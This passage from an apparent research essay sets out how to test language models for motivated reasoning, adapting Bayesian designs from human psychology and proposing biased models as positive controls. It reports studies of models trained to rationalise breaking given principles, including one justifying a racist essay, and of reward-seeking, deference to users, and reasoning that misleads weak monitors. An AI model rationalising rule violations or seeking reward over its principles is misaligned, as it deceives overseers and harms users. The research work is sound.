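All of these methods need access to a model's activations, and steering also requires changing them as the model runs. In practice, this limits outside testers to open-weight models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can run the same tests on their closed models. Results from an open model may not hold for a closed one, since the results for Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS differ so much.

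## Telling bias from reasonable prior belief and other explanations

Suppose a model leans towards "yes" before it reads any studies on the speed limit, rates the favourable studies more highly than the others, and then answers "yes". This could be confirmation bias or a reasonable use of prior knowledge. A model that learned from a large body of sound road-safety research has good reason to expect fewer injuries at lower speeds, and some reason to doubt a study that found otherwise. Psychologists and political scientists also have trouble distinguishing bias from reasonable prior belief when they study people, and testers can adapt some of their solutions.

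### Two honest readers of one study

A traffic engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the limit works, and a councillor thinks there is a 30% chance. Both read a study that concludes it doesn't work. Before seeing the result, both thought the study had a 70% chance of being sound. A sound study is always right, and a flawed one is right half the time.

From the engineer's point of view, a sound study had only a 10% chance of reaching this conclusion, while a flawed one had a 50% chance. The probability that the study is sound is therefore

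0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 32%

The same calculation gives 77% for the councillor. If the study had found that the limit works, the engineer would have given it an 81% chance of being sound and the councillor 58%. The engineer's estimate for the same methods differs by 49 percentage points depending on the result, and neither reader has made a mistake.

The study should also change their beliefs about the limit. The engineer should go from 90% to 61% and the councillor from 30% to 7%, which in both cases divides the odds by 5.7. An engineer who dismissed the study and stayed at 90% would be biased, but a tester couldn't tell that from the engineer's rating of the study alone.

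Druckman and McGrath (2019) made this argument about research on climate change opinions. People who want to be accurate but differ in which evidence they find credible can respond to new information much as people protecting a political identity would. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, also point out that someone who holds a belief because it is welcome will respond to new evidence much like someone who holds it because of good earlier evidence. A model that learned to favour the limit by flattering users could therefore update perfectly from then on, and tests of how it updates would miss the original fault.

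### What else changes when a finding is reversed

Random assignment shows that a treatment made a difference, but not which part of it was responsible. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies this point to two common designs. In one, readers see the same methods reach either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion; in the other, they see the same information attributed to either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Both designs are meant to change only the reader's motivation, but reversing a conclusion also changes how well it fits what the reader already knows, and changing a source can change how much the reader has reason to trust it.

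The objection applies to tests that reverse a speed-limit study or attribute an opinion to a professor. These tests can show that a model treats the two versions differently, but not that the difference is unreasonable.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) used evidence of known strength instead. In the first of two studies, 501 American adults rated how likely 16 political statements, half favouring each party, were to be true. After each rating, they saw a signal, the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times in three. Later they rated the statements again, without a reminder of their first rating or the signal. The signal should double or halve the odds that a statement is true, so someone who starts at 80% should end at 89% after TRUE and 67% after FALSE.

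People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended closer to these benchmarks and showed little sign of greater political bias. This conflicts with Kahan and colleagues' conclusion that people use their skill with numbers to defend their politics. But the two tasks are very different, since a one-word signal gives people much less to argue with than a table of results.

Tappin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. These women rated the research more negatively than other participants did, but substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A tester who recorded only the ratings would have concluded that the women resisted the evidence.

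To test a model, the tester can write statements about many towns, such as "Injuries fell in this town after the limit came in", and follow each with a signal that is right two times in three. The model may respond too strongly or too weakly for reasons unrelated to bias. Guo and colleagues found that hints moved small models even when the prompt warned them not to trust the source. It is more useful to compare favourable and unfavourable signals, each of which should move the log-odds by 0.69. If favourable signals move them by 0.9 and unfavourable ones by 0.3, the model is giving more weight to favourable evidence of the same strength. Because models also tend to underweight their priors, the tester should include statements with a wide range of prior probabilities and estimate the weight given to the prior along with the effects of the two kinds of signal.

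### Messages that carry no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed the evidence altogether. Participants answered factual questions, such as what the American murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave the median of their belief, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that placed the answer either above or below that number. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that never did, and participants had to judge which.

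The message can't help them decide. By their own account, the answer has a 50% chance of being above their median, so

P("greater" | truthful source) = P(answer above median) = 1/2

P("greater" | false source) = P(answer below median) = 1/2

The likelihood ratio is 1, and the same is true of "less". A participant who thought the two sources equally likely should therefore still say 50% after either message. Thaler's model of motivated reasoning adds one more term to Bayes' rule:

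log-odds that the source is truthful = prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio + φ × m

Here m is how much more the person wants the message to be true than false, and φ is how strongly this preference affects their judgement. The log-likelihood ratio is zero by design, so a difference between the two messages must come from the last term.

The main analysis covered nine politicised topics and about 900 people who preferred one of the two American parties. They rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

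The participants also trusted false messages more than true ones on political topics. This may be because earlier motivated reasoning had skewed their guesses. If it made someone's guess too high, a false message would say the answer was greater than the guess, in line with that person's bias, and a true message would say it was less.

Giving too much weight to the prior or underreacting to evidence can't produce the gap, because each affects both messages equally. This is a major strength of the design, but it also means a model can pass the test and still show confirmation bias when it reads real studies.

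### Adapting Thaler's test to a model

The tester first needs the model's median, which may differ from the median of its best guesses. It is better to ask the model, in separate runs, how likely the answer is to exceed various values, and find the value at which the average reply is 50%. Suppose the question is how far injuries fell across a group of towns after the limit came in, and the median is 12%.

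In new conversations, the tester tells the model that a message came from one of two equally likely sources, one always right and the other always wrong. The message is "The fall was greater than 12%" in half the runs and "The fall was less than 12%" in the rest. The model then estimates the probability that the message came from the source that is always right. Suppose its estimates average 61% for "greater" and 48% for "less", a gap of 13 points. Suppose also that "greater" gets 2 points more than "less" on neutral questions, such as the lengths of little-known rivers. Subtracting this general preference leaves 11 points in favour of the limit.

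An inaccurate median could produce a gap this large. If the model assigns a 60% chance to a fall of more than 12%, it should rate "greater" 60% likely and "less" 40% likely, a gap of 20 points without any bias. The tester should check the median with new runs and several wordings. If one version of the prompt mentions that the user campaigned for the limit, the tester should measure a separate median for that version, since the remark may have changed the model's estimate.

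A capable model may also recognise the puzzle and correctly work out that the answer is 50%, but this would show little about how the model behaves when the right answer is harder to calculate.

### Revealing the favoured side before or after the evidence

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that works with ordinary political arguments, for which nobody knows the right likelihood ratio. They kept the information the same and changed when people learned which side they had reason to favour. A Bayesian's final belief shouldn't depend on that timing. But if wanting one side to be right changes how people read the arguments, the effect should be larger when they know which side they favour before they read them.

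In the first study, the possible source of motivation was an endorsement of a ballot proposition by members of the participant's own party. Endorsements influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did, but their timing, before or after the arguments, made no detectable difference. People had apparently treated them as information. In the second study, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Those who had to defend it were about 7% more likely to support it than those who had to attack it when they learned their side only after the arguments, and nearly 12% more likely when they knew their side from the start.

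The tester can do the same by telling a model, either before or after the ten studies, that it will write a speech for the limit's supporters or opponents. Before writing the speech, the model also gives its honest probability that the limit works. Suppose this probability is 12 points higher for the supporters' role than for the opponents' when the role comes before the studies, and 5 points higher when it comes after. The extra 7 points suggest that the role affected how the model read the studies. But models can also weigh the same text differently depending on its position, so the tester should repeat the comparison with equally long instructions about something irrelevant, such as the speech's format.

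Researchers still disagree about how to explain apparent bias in people. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Williams (2025) finds the usual replies to critics of that idea unsuccessful and thinks that progress needs a better theory of how group attachments lead to motivated reasoning.

### Rival explanations for a one-sided answer

A tester can rerun a model from the same starting point as often as necessary, which isn't possible with a person. This makes it practical to check the main explanations other than bias separately.

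| Explanation | Test | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the same prompt | Identical prompts give differences as large as the one observed |
| Position habit | Reorder the studies, then rate one ambiguous study after different first arguments | The answer depends on the order, but the study's rating stays the same |
| Sound prior knowledge | Give favourable and unfavourable signals of equal, known strength | Both move the log-odds equally |
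| Deference to the user | Have the user support the limit, oppose it or give no view | The lean follows the user and disappears when the user gives no view |
| Playing an assigned part | Remove the role, or ask for the calculation before the verdict | The lean disappears without the role, or the calculation is right and only the verdict suits the role |

Deference overlaps with motivated reasoning. A model is being agreeable if a user's campaigning changes only its final answer, but the campaigning has affected its reasoning if it also changes how the model rates the studies. The model's written explanation may not reveal this deference, because it can present it as ordinary trust in an expert. One small model in Guo and colleagues' experiment reasoned, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is," when given a hint from the user's dog.

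Results from models given roles are similarly hard to interpret. Dash and colleagues found that models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona. Prompts meant to reduce the bias made little difference. This could mean that the bias is hard to remove, or that the models were still playing partisans, who might remain biased even when asked to be fair.

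More than one explanation can be true at once. A model may know a lot about road safety, exaggerate what it knows and also defer to the user, so the tester should estimate how much each test reduces the model's lean.

### Whether a model can have a motive

Attributing a motive to a model is useful if it predicts something that a description of the behaviour alone doesn't. A model that chooses the riskier option out of habit should keep choosing it when the circumstances change, whereas a model that chooses it because it expects a grader to approve should switch when it learns that the grader prefers caution.

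In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) describes a test that Apollo Research and OpenAI based on this idea. They took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and trained each on invented documents about what its grader favors and what another authority, such as the law, favors. They then tracked which one each version preferred to please. When vigji tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model, the effect didn't appear.

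There is also a theoretical reason to expect something like a motive. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training for reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average than keeping it, even after penalties for getting caught, training can favour reasoning in which the model treats the rule as an obstacle.

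One argument against calling a model's reasoning "motivated" is that researchers often use the word for behaviour that need not involve a motive. Mirtaheri and Belkin call it motivated reasoning when a model switches to a hinted answer and justifies it without mentioning the hint. This definition is clear and anyone can apply it, but the behaviour of a model that copies suggestions out of habit would also meet it. It therefore seems best to say what a model's answers favour and under which conditions, and to speak of a motive only when the behaviour changes with what the model has learned about the consequences.

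### Checking the tests on models with a known bias

A test that finds no bias is informative only if it would have detected bias had the model been biased. Testers can check this by running the test on a positive control, a model they have deliberately made biased. Howe and Carroll (2025) created such models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning.

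The researchers trained five versions of the model, one to comply with harmful requests and the other four to prefer, respectively, risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs. For each training question, they generated 16 responses and trained the model on the best and the worst, going through the questions ten times. They then gave the model a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training went on, all five versions followed these principles less and increasingly wrote reasoning that explained the violations away. One response justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the anger it caused would help combat racism.

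Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 responses from the model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. When the researchers grouped the scores into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.80.

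The most convincing part of the design is the comparison between pairs of models trained in opposite directions. A model trained towards risk produced rationalizations for choosing the gamble, and one trained towards safety produced rationalizations for avoiding it, so neither the questions nor the judge's preferences can easily explain both results.

The judge may have been partly scoring disobedience rather than the quality of the reasoning, since it could see the principles and its scores worsened about as fast as the models' compliance. A tester could check this by having the judge score responses that openly admit to breaking a rule and others that give a valid reason for an exception. In four of the five settings, the prompt also asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which encourages rationalisation. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but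 motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no error bars.

They also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could accurately write out a distorted line of thought, so evidence that a chain of thought produced the answer doesn't show that the reasoning was fair. In monitoring, reading a model's reasoning can make a weak overseer worse at spotting a violation than reading the answer alone.

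Models can also learn this habit from other models. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026), the teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Student models trained on its responses, including versions of Gemma 4 12B and a DeepSeek model, began to rationalise too. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either option, so no response in the data broke a rule.

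Removing bad examples from training data may therefore not remove the habit. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar result for other traits, including confusion about dates. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts from the training data didn't.

These models are convenient positive controls because the tester knows the direction of their bias. They may also be easier to detect than a model whose bias arose by accident, since narrow training can leave unusually strong traces. Testers can train several versions with different proportions of biased examples to find the weakest bias that the test can detect.

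### Negative controls

A test also needs cases where it should find no bias. In koghuashvili's experiment, three Qwen students learned from the biased teacher and three from the original Qwen3.5-9B, using the same three kinds of data. If the students of the original model had also started to rationalise, the cause would have been the questions or the training procedure.

If the planted cue is a remark that the user campaigned for a speed limit, a simple negative control is to replace it with an irrelevant remark of the same form, such as that the user campaigned for a new library. If the library remark changes the model's answer about speed limits as much as the original remark does, the model is reacting to personal remarks in general.

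The most important control is an unbiased reader with a strong prior. The traffic engineer in the earlier example is such a reader, and would fail a test based on ratings with a gap of 49 points. The tester can simulate this kind of reader with a short program and run the whole analysis on its answers. To match a real model's task more closely, the tester can invent a disease and a treatment for it. The prompt describes 20 sound trials of the treatment, 18 of them favourable, then gives the model a new study in its original or reversed form. The trials justify a strong prior, and the tester can calculate roughly how much the two ratings should differ. A much larger gap is evidence of bias.

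### A verdict from three tests

Suppose a tester runs three of these tests to find out whether a model exaggerates the case for the speed limit. The model rates a study's method at 7.4 out of 10 when injuries fell and 5.9 when they rose. In Thaler's test, it rates favourable messages 11 points more likely to be true than unfavourable ones. But a favourable signal of known accuracy moves its log-odds by 0.66 and an unfavourable one by 0.71, both close to the correct 0.69.

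Counting votes would give two to one for bias, but the tests aren't equally informative. The tester has already run each one on 40 cases with a known bias and 40 unbiased cases with strong priors, and can compare how often each result occurred in the two groups:

| Test | Result for this model | How often biased cases gave this result | How often unbiased cases did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
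| Reversed study | Bias found | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.5 |
| Thaler's test | Bias found | 24 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 |
| Signals of known accuracy | No bias found | 12 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 1/3 |

The reversed study adds little because strong priors alone usually produce the same result. If the three tests are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 6 × 1/3 = 3, which raises the probability of bias from 50% to 75%. Leaving out the test with the ratio of 1/3, which is evidence against bias, would have raised it to 90%.

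Even the 75% figure is rough. With only 40 unbiased cases, the true false-alarm rate of Thaler's test could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%, and at 23% the probability of bias would be only 57%. The tests also may not be independent. And a tester who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the model was biased would end with a probability of 43%. The model is probably biased, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

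Given this disagreement, a tester could next present the same one-word signals as short study reports, tell the model that two in three are correct, and see whether those that contradict its position lose their effect. A model that protects its position by finding fault with studies could still respond correctly to one-word signals, because they have no method to criticise.
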